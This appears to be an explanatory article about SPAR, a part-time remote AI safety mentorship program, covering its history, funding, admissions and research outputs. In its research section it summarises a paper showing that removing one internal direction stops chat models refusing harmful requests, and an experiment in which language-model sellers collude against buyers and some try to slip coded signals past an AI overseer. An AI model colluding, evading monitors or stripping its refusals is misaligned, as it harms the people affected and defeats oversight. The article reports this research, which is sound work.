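# SPAR, a part-time remote mentorship program for AI safety research

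## What SPAR is, how it began and who runs and funds it

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time, remote program in which people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mentor small teams of less experienced researchers for three months. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and is one part of AI safety, the wider effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, participants choose a workload of 5 to 20 hours a week and range from undergraduates to mid-career professionals with a technical or policy background.

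SPAR mentors propose projects, then choose and supervise the participants, who are called mentees. Each run of the program is called a round and is named for its season and year. A round ends with Demo Day, an online event where teams present posters and talks and meet employers. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024, has run SPAR since the Spring 2025 round.

People in AI safety use the term field-building for work that brings people, skills and organizations into a research field. The best-known field-building program is MATS, a more selective research fellowship that some SPAR mentees later join and some SPAR mentors come from. MATS's *Autumn 2026* round ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, and fellows could apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS is full-time and pays fellows $1,250 a week, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). SPAR mentees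 take part from home while continuing a job or degree, so each extra place costs little to add.

### The first round at Berkeley

SPAR began as a project of the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS), a student club at the University of California, Berkeley. In spring 2023 the club brought together 12 researchers and 38 participants, 17 of them from Berkeley and 21 from elsewhere. The organizers published a retrospective that summer, SPAR (2023), which describes what they had hoped for and what went wrong.

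Most university AI safety groups already offered newcomers some version of AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading course. They had no equally standard next step for technically strong students who had finished the readings and wanted to do something. Several groups had tried running small research programs of their own, and they generally reported being short of mentors and organizers' time. The Berkeley organizers thought one central program serving many campuses could ease both shortages.

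They also saw a lack of opportunities for newer mentors. SERI MATS (now MATS) mostly gave its mentor places to well-established alignment researchers. A graduate student with a good project idea, or someone who had just finished SERI MATS, had no obvious way to find a team. SPAR proposed to let such people supervise undergraduates. The first list of mentors fits that plan fairly well, since four of the 12 were affiliated with SERI MATS. Three came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, three from the research nonprofit FAR AI, and one each from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and the AI company Anthropic. Their projects included finding hidden backdoors in small models and studying whether trained agents learn to evade being shut down. One mentor offered open-source software work as practice for research engineering.

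SPAR's stated aim was to produce "counterfactual alignment researchers", meaning people who would not have entered the field without the program. This is much harder than giving students a good semester, and SPAR has been associated with the aim ever since.

Stanford AI Alignment, a university group, had already run a similar program called the Supervised Program in Alignment Research. Gabe Mukobi and Aaron Scher shared its materials with BASIS, whose organizers acknowledged that they "drew heavily" on them and also adopted the name. Three years later, SPAR's list of projects named an Aaron Scher as a mentor from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The BASIS organizers also looked to the OxAI Safety Hub, a program at Oxford whose organizers helped assign project tasks, but at Berkeley they left the projects to the mentors once the teams existed. This saved a good deal of work in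 the middle of the semester but made it hard to tell which projects were drifting. They wrote that they would want to know this next time.

Berkeley participants could earn research credits through Stuart Russell, the group's faculty advisor. Participants who had not studied AI safety at about the depth of the introductory course had to take a class taught by the student organizers. The program also included a weekend retreat with the Stanford group and ended with presentations.

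The organizers' list of their own faults is frank:

- They began preparing about one month before the semester. One of them had expected three to five projects and got about a dozen.
- Most of the work fell on a single organizer, partly because so much of it was urgent email between applicants and mentors and partly because that person did not delegate.
- They had not thought through each step of the application process, and they had little time to advertise.
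- They had no money. They had heard that similar student programs had failed to get funding, so they did not apply, and they could not promptly repay participants for computing costs.

These problems came from a volunteer group doing administrative work at short notice, not from the idea of matching students with mentors. They partly explain why SPAR later left the universities.

### From three campuses to Kairos

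For fall 2023, BASIS joined with groups at Stanford and Georgia Tech. Sett announced that the three groups would match students around the world with "advisors", SPAR's term for mentors at the time. They took applications in two waves to fit different academic calendars. The first wave had 18 projects, mostly in alignment research, and the organizers asked for more governance and engineering projects for the second. SPAR's *For Mentors* described the program's main value as putting project proposals and applications in one place so that teams could form across institutions. The same three groups organized the Spring 2024 round. SPAR told applicants that projects in that round would last at least three months and could continue longer if a team wished.

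By the summer of 2024, the students had handed SPAR over to new organizers, whom SPAR (2024) described only as "a small team outside the university organizing ecosystem". The program also opened to non-students. The Summer 2024 round ran entirely online from June 14 to September 10, with separate lists of technical and governance projects.

Later in 2024, Kairos announced that it was launching and taking over two existing programs, SPAR and the Fieldbuilder Support Program. The latter paired organizers of university AI safety groups with experienced advisers and had recently left the Centre for Effective Altruism. *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024), a call for mentors from that November, dates the handover to the Spring 2025 round.

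At the launch, Kairos described SPAR as "now on its fifth iteration", but it is unclear which round that was. The rounds in spring and fall 2023 and spring and summer 2024 make four. The fifth could be Spring 2025, for which preparations had started, or a fall 2024 round about which little is on record. The table below omits the possible fall 2024 round.

### How large the rounds have been

Planned figures in the table come from calls for applications and other forecasts. Actual figures come from counts the organizers gave during or after a round, except for round numbers, which come from Kairos's job advertisements.

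| Round | Projects | Mentors | Mentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 11 listed (actual) | 12 (actual) | 38 (actual) |
| Fall 2023 | 18 in the first wave (actual) | | |
| Spring 2024 | | | |
| Summer 2024 | | | |
| Spring 2025 | 46 (planned) | over 40 (actual) | over 150 (actual) |
| Fall 2025 | 80+ (planned); 80 (actual) | | over 200 (planned); 309 (actual) |
| Spring 2026 | 137 listed (planned) | 130+ (actual) | 400+ (actual) |
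| Fall 2026 | | | well over 500 (planned) |

SPAR advertised 46 projects for Spring 2025. In a hiring post early that year, Kairos wrote that the program served over 150 people under more than 40 mentors. SPAR (2025) expected to accept over 200 mentees for the next round. According to Kairos's profile on the job site Idealist, that round had 309 mentees in 55 countries.

Sources differ on the number of projects in Fall 2025. That profile gives 80, but *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) advertised more than 90 projects at the event. SPAR opened the following round with 130+ projects and described this as an increase of about 50 percent, which implies about 87 in the fall. Some projects start before the official date, and the organizers may not always have counted these the same way.

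SPAR had listed 137 projects for Spring 2026 by the day applicants were due to hear whether they had a place. Kairos' job advertisement, *Head of SPAR*, gives a figure of 400+ mentees "per round" but doesn't specify the round. It must be Spring 2026, since Fall 2025 had only 309 mentees. For Fall 2026 there is only a forecast. When Kairos (2026) announced its new funding, it expected to accept "well over 500" mentees.

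Public numbers suggest that SPAR has more than tripled in size in three rounds under Kairos, which is fast growth but less than the "quintupled in size" claimed in the same announcement. The forecast intake of 500 mentees is a little over three times the 150 in Spring 2025, the first round Kairos ran, and the 137 projects are about three times the 46 in that round. The claim could still be right if Kairos measured from the last round before the handover. The size of that round is not on record, but 100 to 120 mentees would be consistent with the claim. The fall intake may also have been far above the forecast. In 2025, the forecast was "over 200" and the actual number was 309.

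SPAR grew by adding projects, and teams did not get noticeably bigger. There were about three mentees per project in Spring 2025, nearly four in Fall 2025 and about three again in Spring 2026. So SPAR has grown about as fast as it could find mentors, and it said it had not changed its admission bar for mentors.

Some of the new projects came from widening the program's scope. In 2023 nearly all projects were alignment research. Fall 2025 offered more than 30 policy projects, and Spring 2026 was open to any project related to making sure that "transformative AI goes well", including biosecurity for the first time. Alignment, which is part of the program's name, now accounts for less than half of its work. In the Spring 2026 round, about 58 projects fell under alignment, evaluations and control, about 45 under policy and governance, 11 under biosecurity and six under the welfare of AI systems,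 though these categories overlap.

### Money

The first round had no budget. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, later recommended a grant of $189,350 to SPAR for matching aspiring researchers with mentors. Open Philanthropy does not specify in its grant description which rounds the money covered. The most likely period is between the summer of 2023 and the handover in late 2024, because the recipient was SPAR rather than Kairos.

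SPAR probably did not spend the whole sum. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists a grant to SPAR with the same wording but an amount of $13,300, about 7 percent of the original figure. Neither funder gives a reason. Most of the money may have gone unspent or been returned when SPAR changed hands, but that is a guess. The larger figure is therefore not a reliable measure of what the early rounds cost.

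Kairos also received its own grants from the same source. Good Ventures lists a grant of $886,285 to improve the talent pipeline through advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship programs for AI safety groups. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*, a copy of the grant record, dates it to October 2024. That description fits the work with university groups better than SPAR. Kairos received another $195,000 for general support in June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). Neither grant shows how much SPAR alone costs.

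Then, around September 2026, came a grant on another scale. Coefficient Giving committed $50 million to Kairos over two years, which Kairos called one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety field-building so far. The sum is about 46 times the two earlier Kairos grants together. It pays for the whole organization, and SPAR is one program among several. Kairos also runs:

- the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives money and mentorship to organizers of university groups;
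- the Generator Residency, for people who build and run projects instead of doing research;
- the Global Challenges Project, a series of workshops on careers in AI safety and biosecurity.

The planned additions are an incubator for new organizations, a team for short-term projects and a shared database of job candidates. Kairos has not published SPAR's share.

Salaries will take only a small part of the money. Kairos planned to have 18 staff by the end of 2026. Even if all of them earned $270,000, the highest base salary in the hiring announcement, salaries would total less than $5 million a year, out of an average of $25 million. The rest has to go to programs. For SPAR, Kairos wrote that it would stop trying to limit variable costs such as computing and would hire research managers to support less experienced mentors.

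### Staff and control

Agustín Covarrubias and Neav Topaz co-founded Kairos and lead it as co-directors. Covarrubias previously led support for AI safety groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism and worked as a software engineer at the research organization Rethink Priorities. Kairos had a very small staff for most of its history. In early 2025 the founders were looking for their third employee, and in January 2026, a month after a round with 309 mentees had finished, it still had only three staff. Kairos had also advertised in October 2025 for a part-time SPAR contractor at $25 to $45 an hour.

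Kairos deliberately kept its team small and wanted programs it could add people to at little cost, which suited SPAR. By 2026, though, Kairos acknowledged in an advertisement for a head of SPAR that the program had "outgrown the bandwidth currently available to it". The new head would be responsible for everything from recruiting mentors to matching teams, much of which one overworked student had done between classes in 2023. The salary was $170,000 to $230,000. The head would also consider ideas such as paying stipends to mentors, mentees or both, adding a third round each year and managing the research more closely.

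By the time Kairos announced the $50 million, it had filled the post, though it did not name the person. Its staff had grown from three to 12, and it was recruiting for ten roles, only one of them in SPAR. A commenter under the announcement warned against growing too quickly and worried most that Kairos was spreading itself "quite thin" across so many new directions. That worry is fair for SPAR because, although the program now has its own lead, the directors have to divide their attention between it and half a dozen newer projects.

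Kairos describes itself as a nonprofit based in San Francisco. A commenter who runs a university group and does not work for Kairos called it a 501(c)(3), the standard American category of tax-exempt charity. Kairos names no board of directors in its Idealist profile or in the funding announcement, though in the announcement it promised to invest in "organizational maturity and governance".

The clearest outside influence on record comes from Coefficient Giving, which made all the grants described above. Kairos thanked the funder, and in particular Asya Bergal and the team that handles this kind of grant, for pushing it to be ambitious and for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. Mentors and mentees are unlikely to notice this influence during a three-month project. It matters more to other donors, because SPAR's size and direction over the next two years depend heavily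 on one grantmaking team's judgment.

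## Proposing a project, applying and forming a team

Every SPAR team starts with a mentor's proposal. For Spring 2026, SPAR took proposals from November 5 to December 5 and announced the accepted ones on December 15. Mentees could apply to those projects from December 17 to January 14. They heard back in the first week of February, and research began on February 16.

### Who may mentor and what they may propose

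SPAR looks for mentors with at least the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS alum. Senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty members and professionals at a lab may propose any project within SPAR's focus areas. Junior graduate students and MATS alumni have to stay close to the research they already do. Anyone else needs "legible credentials" for leading that particular project, and SPAR accepts undergraduates as mentors only in exceptional circumstances.

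The limit on junior mentors gives mentees some protection, because a second-year PhD student can usually tell when an experiment in a familiar area has gone wrong but may well miss it in a neighboring field. The rules were looser when SPAR first expanded beyond Berkeley. It would consider a proposal from anyone "legibly qualified to lead the project they suggest" and asked for as little as one hour a week, compared with the current minimum of two.

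A proposed project has to fit into one part-time round, with a team no larger than the mentor can comfortably supervise. The proposal also needs a clear theory of change, an account of how the results would help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Biosecurity projects need not be about AI, so long as they could help prevent or limit an attack that AI made possible. SPAR rarely accepts laboratory work, because the program is remote.

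It is hard to say how strict the vetting is, because SPAR's calls for mentors don't give an acceptance rate for mentors. MATS accepted 27 percent of prospective mentors for its Winter 2026 program, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. In Spring 2026 SPAR had ten days between the deadline and its decisions, and Kairos had about three staff, so nobody can have spent long on each proposal unless they started reading before the deadline.

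Once SPAR accepts a proposal, it advertises the project and handles the administration. The mentor writes the application questions, decides how many mentees to take and chooses them. A mentor who finds no good match doesn't have to take anyone. The Berkeley organizers gave mentors this freedom in 2023 partly because they hoped it would attract senior researchers, who have little reason to accept a team that someone else picked. As a result, applicants can't be sure that a listed project will go ahead.

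### The mentors and subjects of Spring 2026

SPAR listed 137 projects for Spring 2026, with the mentors' affiliations. Grouped by the first affiliation named, 48 came from nonprofits such as Apollo Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 44 from universities and academic institutes. Another 13 came from think tanks, 11 from people on research fellowships, 10 from independent researchers, 8 from companies and one from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. Two had no clear affiliation. This count ignores second affiliations, which many mentors have, and the line between a nonprofit and a think tank is a matter of judgment.

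Few mentors work at the largest AI companies. Google DeepMind is listed first for only two projects, Anthropic appears only through its fellowship program, and OpenAI does not appear. Kairos listed Anthropic first among mentors' employers in its advertisement for a head of SPAR, so a mentee who wants to work with lab staff should check the current list. An affiliation does not mean the employer backs the project. For example, Gabriel Kulp, who works at the policy research organization RAND, offered two projects in a personal capacity, with a note that RAND did not endorse them.

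Some mentors listed several projects. Charles Martinet had six, and Aaron Scher, Anemone Franz and Daniel Tan had four each, including a few shared with other mentors. SPAR expects mentors to give 2 to 10 hours a week, which is not enough to supervise six teams closely, so mentors probably listed some projects as alternatives to see which drew good applicants.

The projects vary widely. Christos Ziakas and Elliott Thornley proposed a benchmark for whether language models can still be shut down when, for example, a task gives them a reason to keep running. Alex Mark wanted to study how Japan's samurai lost their position during the Meiji Restoration and what that implies for people whom AI displaces. Katherine Stansifer of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, offered work on software that looks for engineered viruses in genetic data. For one project, Scher let the mentee choose any topic highly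 relevant to the team's work on AI governance.

In 2023 SPAR listed little besides alignment research, a project on detecting misinformation and the one offering software engineering practice. It had nothing suitable for a student who wanted to work on history, law or viruses.

SPAR widened its scope in steps. By Spring 2025, agucova was asking for projects in policy, strategy and security as well as technical safety. For Spring 2026, SPAR also invited work on biosecurity, the welfare of AI systems and "gradual disempowerment", the worry that people will slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy and government. Besides the large alignment and policy groups, SPAR counted about 21 projects on security, 18 on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a model's internal workings) and seven on the philosophy of AI.

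The newest subjects depend on a few mentors. By the time mentees were due to hear back, 13 projects were labeled biosecurity, up from 11 at the announcement. Nine mentors led them, and one of the nine, Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, led four. If two or three such mentors skip a round, a biologist will have far fewer projects to choose from.

### What mentors look for

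Technical mentors often want a background in computer science, machine learning, mathematics, physics, biology or cybersecurity. Policy mentors often want a background in law, economics, political science, public policy or international relations.

SPAR does not require research experience and reports that many mentees have none. But each mentor sets the standard for getting in, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* describes research experience as "always advantageous". In 2023, successful applicants tended to have good research experience in machine learning.

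According to the same advice, technical projects typically require strong coding skills, knowledge of machine learning and an intuition for how models behave. SPAR suggests preparing with ARENA, a technical curriculum for people entering AI safety, and by replicating published papers. For policy projects, writing matters most, so SPAR recommends producing writing samples, for instance by choosing an AI policy topic for a class paper or starting a blog. Many mentors also want a specific skill, such as fine-tuning models or a certain programming language, and will turn down even a brilliant applicant who lacks it.

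Applicants fill in a general form and then answer separate questions for each project. SPAR advises them to be concrete by naming the models and tools they have used instead of writing "ML experience", and by explaining both what a proposed experiment is and why it would work. Most mentors in Fall 2025 read applications as they arrived, according to SPAR (2025), so applying early helped.

One applicant in that round, yeedrag (2025), reported in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* applying to five projects, two of which had no project-specific questions. The written part took eight hours. Two mentors then interviewed the applicant for about 30 minutes each, mostly about the project and the written answers. SPAR asked for no references. The same person spent 22 hours on an application to MATS, which included a coding test, a work test and two references, and did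 not get an offer from MATS.

The SPAR application nearly failed too, because of a mix-up. yeedrag received an email rejecting all five applications. Both mentors who had held interviews then got in touch to ask what had happened. The answer surprised them, apparently because they had misunderstood how selection worked. Kairos sorted it out and yeedrag joined the round. This is a single case, but it shows that a mentor's choice must go through SPAR's matching system before it becomes an offer, and that mistakes can happen in the process. An applicant who is rejected after a good interview therefore has good reason to write to the mentor.

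### How many people get in

The figures below are for people, not project applications. For the two most recent rounds, the number of places is a lower bound, so the acceptance rate is too.

| Round | Applicants | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 96 | 38 | 40% |
| Fall 2025 | about 1,700 (implied) | 309 | about 18% |
| Spring 2026 | 2,400 | 400+ | at least 17% |
| Fall 2026 | 6,000 | well over 500 (forecast) | at least 8% |

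In 2023 Berkeley students had an advantage because mentors saw their applications first. Half of the 34 Berkeley applicants got in, compared with about a third of the 62 from elsewhere. The Fall 2025 acceptance rate comes from yeedrag, and the number of applicants is the 309 mentees divided by that rate.

The two latest totals probably count people rather than project applications, although one person can apply to many projects. Kairos (2026) wrote that SPAR "received 6,000 applications this round", up from 2,400 six months before. The 2,400 fits the "2,000+ applicants per cohort" that Kairos cited in its advertisement for a head of SPAR. If the 2,400 were project applications and people sent three each, only 800 people would have applied for more than 400 places. Half of them would have got in, which is implausible when the rate one round earlier was 18 percent. The 6,000 probably counts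 people too, since Kairos compared the two numbers directly.

The acceptance rate held steady at 17 or 18 percent while SPAR grew, then fell sharply in Fall 2026. Even if SPAR took 700 people, the rate would be only 12 percent. SPAR would still be easier to get into than MATS, which accepted 4.3 percent of first-stage applicants in Summer 2025 and about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. A strong applicant's chances have probably fallen less than the overall rate. Kairos found that many of the extra applications were of lower quality and that the number of good ones had grown more slowly.

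The surge also makes more work for mentors. If the 6,000 applicants sent three applications each and SPAR offered about 170 projects, both of which are guesses, the average mentor would have more than 100 applications to read. At five minutes each, that would take about nine hours. Kairos wrote that the new wave of interest had forced it to automate much of its operations and screening work. It did not explain whether an automatic filter removes any SPAR applicants before a mentor sees them, which would leave mentors without full control over whom they choose.

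### Does it help to apply to more projects?

SPAR encourages people to apply to many projects, citing acceptance rates from Fall 2025. Of those who applied to one or two projects, 13 percent got into at least one. The rate was 20 percent for those who applied to three to five and 33 percent for six to ten. The overall rate was 18 percent, so at most about a quarter of applicants can have applied to six to ten projects.

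SPAR's explanation is that mentors evaluate every application independently, so each one is another chance. The evaluations are independent, but that does not make the outcomes statistically independent. If they were, and every application had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* applications would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If people in the lowest group sent 1.5 applications on average, their 13 percent success rate implies that *p* is about 9 percent, and the formula then predicts the rates for the other two groups.

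| Applications sent | Assumed average | Predicted rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.5 | 13% (used to set *p*) | 13% |
| 3–5 | 4 | 31% | 20% |
| 6–10 | 8 | 52% | 33% |

People who applied widely did much worse than independent chances would predict. The size of the gap depends on the average number of applications assumed for each group. The gap nearly disappears in the most extreme case, where everyone in the three groups sent exactly two, three and six applications. The formula then gives 19 and 34 percent for the upper two groups, almost the same as the actual rates. It is unlikely that all three groups were at those limits.

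The gap probably exists because one person's applications tend to succeed or fail together. Every mentor receives the same résumé and writing, so whatever puts off one will often put off others. A commenter on *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a post about another program, suspected that some applicants in such competitions have a good chance and most have almost none.

A made-up example shows how well this could fit SPAR. Suppose 37 of every 100 applicants have a 25 percent chance at each project and the other 63 have no chance anywhere. The same averages then give success rates of 13, 25 and 33 percent, much closer to the real ones. A strong applicant would have a 58 percent chance of a place after three applications, 76 percent after five and 90 percent after eight. The other 63 would gain nothing from applying to more projects and would do better to build their skills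 and try again in a later round.

The figures also don't show that sending more applications caused the higher success rates. People who apply to eight projects may be keener, better prepared or have skills that suit more projects, any of which would help them even if they applied to only two. Applications also take time, so someone who rushes ten may do worse with each mentor than someone who writes four good ones. An extra application of the same quality can only help, but these figures don't show by how much.

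Which projects a person applies to may matter more than how many. In Fall 2025, the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. Teams averaged nearly four mentees that round, so a typical applicant to the most popular project had less than a 2 percent chance of getting in. Most of the five applicants to the least popular project could have got in if the mentor thought them suitable. SPAR puts a badge on projects with few applications, but the badge attracts applicants, so those places can fill quickly.

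yeedrag's advice is to apply to about five projects and not only to those with famous mentors. That seems sensible for most people, since five careful applications took one person a working day. The first ones should go to projects that ask for skills the applicant already has, and at least one or two of the five should be projects that few others have noticed.

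## Carrying out a project and the research that has resulted

### The course of a round

After a mentor chooses a team, the mentees have about 13 weeks to work on the project. Each works 5 to 20 hours a week, or 65 to 260 hours in total, which is less than seven weeks of full-time work. In 2025, SPAR expected mentors to meet the whole team weekly and each mentee every week or two. The median team that spring had three mentees. Meeting such a team for an hour a week, and each mentee for half an hour every other week, would take an average of 1.75 hours a week. A mentor who works the two-hour minimum would have almost no time left to read code or drafts.

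SPAR paid neither mentors nor mentees in 2025, but it helps with research costs. For Spring 2026, projects could apply for grants of up to $30,000 for expenses such as computing and access to commercial models. Teams also had to report on their progress, with a midterm and a final report in 2025 and "regular written reports" in 2026.

The May 2025 Demo Day took place in Gather Town, an online space where visitors walk between posters. It included an hour for posters, an hour for short talks and a 90-minute career fair. SPAR offered $2,000 each for the best poster and the best talk, and $1,000 for each of three runners-up (SPAR, 2025). Employers at the fair included METR, which tests what AI models can do, and the interpretability company Goodfire. According to Topaz and colleagues, the career fair that December was open only to SPAR participants for half an hour before the public could join.

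Teams can then stop or continue. SPAR reports that many continue, and those that want to publish often have to, because three months of part-time work is rarely enough to do the research and finish a paper.

### How projects drift

The Berkeley organizers worried in 2023 that projects can drift without anyone noticing, which is a risk for any part-time team. Such a team can easily lose two weeks to exams or a broken experiment, and a mentor who meets with it for an hour a week may not realize how far behind it is until it is too late. The rules for an early fall round did little to prevent this, because SPAR allowed mentors to act as consultants and let the students manage the project among themselves.

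Very large teams make drift harder to spot. Of the 43 projects listed for the May 2025 Demo Day, one had 17 mentees and another had 24, each with two mentors. Meeting each of 24 mentees for half an hour every other week takes six hours a week, not counting time spent reading their work. SPAR advised mentors not to accept more mentees than they could supervise properly, but set no upper limit.

The midterm report is the main safeguard, since it makes a team write down what it has done while there is still time to change course. The research managers that Kairos is hiring should also help. Kairos' *SPAR Research Manager*, a 2026 job advertisement, lists checking in with mentors throughout the round, having brief one-to-one chats with mentees and following up when midterm feedback shows a problem. A single manager would need 100 hours to give each of 400 mentees 15 minutes. A chat that short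 is enough to find out that a team has stopped meeting, but probably not that a diligent team's experiment is badly designed.

SPAR has not published how many projects fail. It advertised 46 projects for Spring 2025 and listed 43 for Demo Day, so only a few disappeared altogether, though some of the 43 may have had little to present.

### Early papers and shared credit

The first round produced at least three public write-ups, which SPAR included in an incomplete list in the summer of 2023. Kellin Pelrine and colleagues studied the use of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, against misinformation. The student research workshop at ACL 2023, a major conference on language processing, accepted their paper. Simon Lermen, Teun van der Weij and Leon Lang tested whether language models in written scenarios avoid being shut down. Erik Jenner and colleagues compared several methods for checking explanations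 of how a neural network works.

These are now mainly of historical interest, because the models of early 2023 are many generations old, but the questions remain more relevant. Pelrine and Lermen both mentored SPAR projects in Spring 2025, on "information safety" and the dangers of language model agents. In the same round, Elliott Thornley supervised an attempt to train agents that people can shut down.

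Of the SPAR-related papers, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) appeared at the most prestigious venue, the main NeurIPS conference, which is one of the most competitive in machine learning. It grew out of SPAR work under the mentor Nina Rimsky, but the team produced it in MATS.

The paper is about how chat models represent the choice to refuse a harmful request. The researchers found that refusal in each model they studied depended on a single direction, a particular pattern in the model's internal activity. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when this pattern was absent, and refused harmless ones when the researchers added it.

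*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared 11 sets of refusals and found that they had different directions. Refusals on safety grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals caused by an unclear request or a missing ability. Yet steering a model along any of these directions had much the same effect on its behavior. The 2024 result therefore oversimplifies what happens inside a model, but it still describes fairly well how to change the model's behavior.

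SPAR deserves part of the credit for starting the refusal paper, which became a NeurIPS paper through work done in MATS. If both programs count the paper as their own output, a funder who adds up the two lists will count it twice. The programs share enough people that this could happen again. For example, Andy Arditi, the paper's first author, was a SPAR mentor by Spring 2025.

### An experiment on collusion

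Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) state that they did all the work for *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* as part of SPAR. Andy Liu of Carnegie Mellon University was their mentor in Spring 2025, and all five of his mentees are co-authors. They presented the paper at a workshop of ICML 2025, another leading machine learning conference.

They wanted to know when AI agents that sell goods will collude against buyers. Their simulated market had five buyers and five sellers, all language models, trading an unnamed heavy metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90.

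In every round, each buyer could post one bid and each seller one asking price, and each could trade at most one lot. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. If a bid met or exceeded the asking price, the trade went through at the average of the two, so a bid of $94 and an asking price of $92 gave a price of $93. The agents kept notes from round to round. The team randomly drew the first bids from $80 to $85 and the first asking prices from $95 to $100 to stop odd opening offers from shaping a whole session.

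In the basic version, all the sellers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and could message each other once per round. The team then varied three things:

- **Messages.** The sellers either could or could not communicate, with ten sessions of each kind.
- **Models.** The sellers were all GPT-4.1, all Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or three of the first and two of the second.
- **Pressure.** Some sellers received a note from their company's chief executive, threatening to decommission them if they did not keep profit margins healthy. Others learned that an overseer, also a language model, was reading their messages. If it found strong collusion, the sellers could send no more than five characters at a time from then on.

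Another model scored each seller's private reasoning for signs of coordination, on a scale from 1 to 4. The table gives results for the GPT-4.1 sellers, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the price. The last column is a rough estimate, found by dividing total profit by the average profit per lot. The sellers could have sold at most 150 lots in a session.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
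|---|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 | 45 |
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 | 80 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 | 60 |
| Messages and executive's threat | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 | 25 |
| Messages, overseer and threat | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 | 30 |

Sellers that could talk coordinated more and kept their asking prices above $90, but they earned less in total because, by the estimates, they sold only about half as many lots. Buyers were also worse off, since they paid more when they did buy and often got nothing.

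The evidence that messages raised the prices buyers paid is fairly weak. The confidence intervals with and without messages overlap, and the interval with messages includes the competitive price of $90. The higher asking prices and the sellers' reasoning are better evidence of collusion.

The executive's threat had a much clearer effect on price, and adding the overseer hardly reduced it. But this may not show collusion either. The note told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades, so each had a reason to hold out for a high price even without colluding. Agrawal and colleagues mention this possibility.

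Without the threat, the overseer did reduce prices and coordination. Some sellers tried to get around the message limit with single characters, such as a downward arrow that could mean "lower your price". One GPT-4.1 seller planned to ask about the other sellers' views "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

The choice of model mattered less. Average prices were $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with Claude sellers and $89.37 with a mix of the two, and the intervals overlap. The Claude sellers were more willing to compromise with buyers. Both models date from early 2025, so the differences are weak evidence about current ones.

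This is a good result for one part-time round. The team used a version of GPT-4.1 that came out on April 14, nine weeks after the round began, so they must have run the reported experiments late in the project. A 2026 paper by other researchers, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, cites the work.

### A larger study and a policy paper

A team from Fall 2025 ran a much larger study, this time with human participants. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked whether people and an AI model make better judgments together than either does alone. If so, people could help supervise AI systems that are already more accurate than they are. Rishub Jain, who led the project, had earlier found such a benefit in fact-checking, and the team wanted to see whether it extended to other tasks.

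The team collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and more than 420 people recruited online also gave answers. They then used the model's and the people's confidence to decide whose answer to accept.

On the 952 questions in the main test, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time and the majority answer from people was right 49.9 percent of the time. The best combination of the two reached 69.3 percent, a gain of about four questions over the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, and the model's confidence could not be used to identify them. On the deception tasks, where human help would matter most for safety, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

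The team also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, when the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7 percent. But nearly all of the clear improvement came on questions the model had got right. People were mostly copying good suggestions, and the study found no significant improvement in how well they caught the model's mistakes.

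Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4 percent chance of detecting a gain as small as the 0.4 points they saw in the main test. That is barely above the 5 percent false-alarm rate that such tests normally allow, so the gain could easily be luck. The participants were also not experts, and the team used only one model. The more useful finding is that confidence is a poor guide to when people should step in.

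The paper came out in May 2026, about five months after the round ended, as a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. Its authors give SPAR unusually strong credit, writing that it provided funding and helped with recruiting, and that the project "would not have existed without them".

Liam Epstein was one of the 17 mentees on a Spring 2025 policy project about economic risks from advanced AI, which Deric Cheng and Justin Bullock supervised. He wrote a paper on sovereign wealth funds (government-owned investment funds), which the research organization Convergence Analysis published as part of its SPAR economics fellowship. Jacobine (2025) posted the abstract on the forum LessWrong under the title *Lead, Own, Share*.

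Epstein argues that democratic governments should use such funds to buy stakes in AI, for example in computing infrastructure, suppliers and leading AI companies. This would give the public some of the profits and the state some influence over how the technology develops. He compares holdings ranging from small stakes to majority control and discusses the political obstacles. He argues by analogy with natural resources and earlier state-led development, so the paper has no experimental result to check. Epstein wrote it alone, which suggests that the team's 17 mentees worked on separate papers. If so, they may have been easier to supervise than a team of that size would usually be.

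### Do most projects lead to papers?

SPAR tells applicants that most projects lead to "published papers or preprints with mentee co-authors". This is a lower standard than peer-reviewed publication, and the works described above show that "paper" can refer to a wide range of work.

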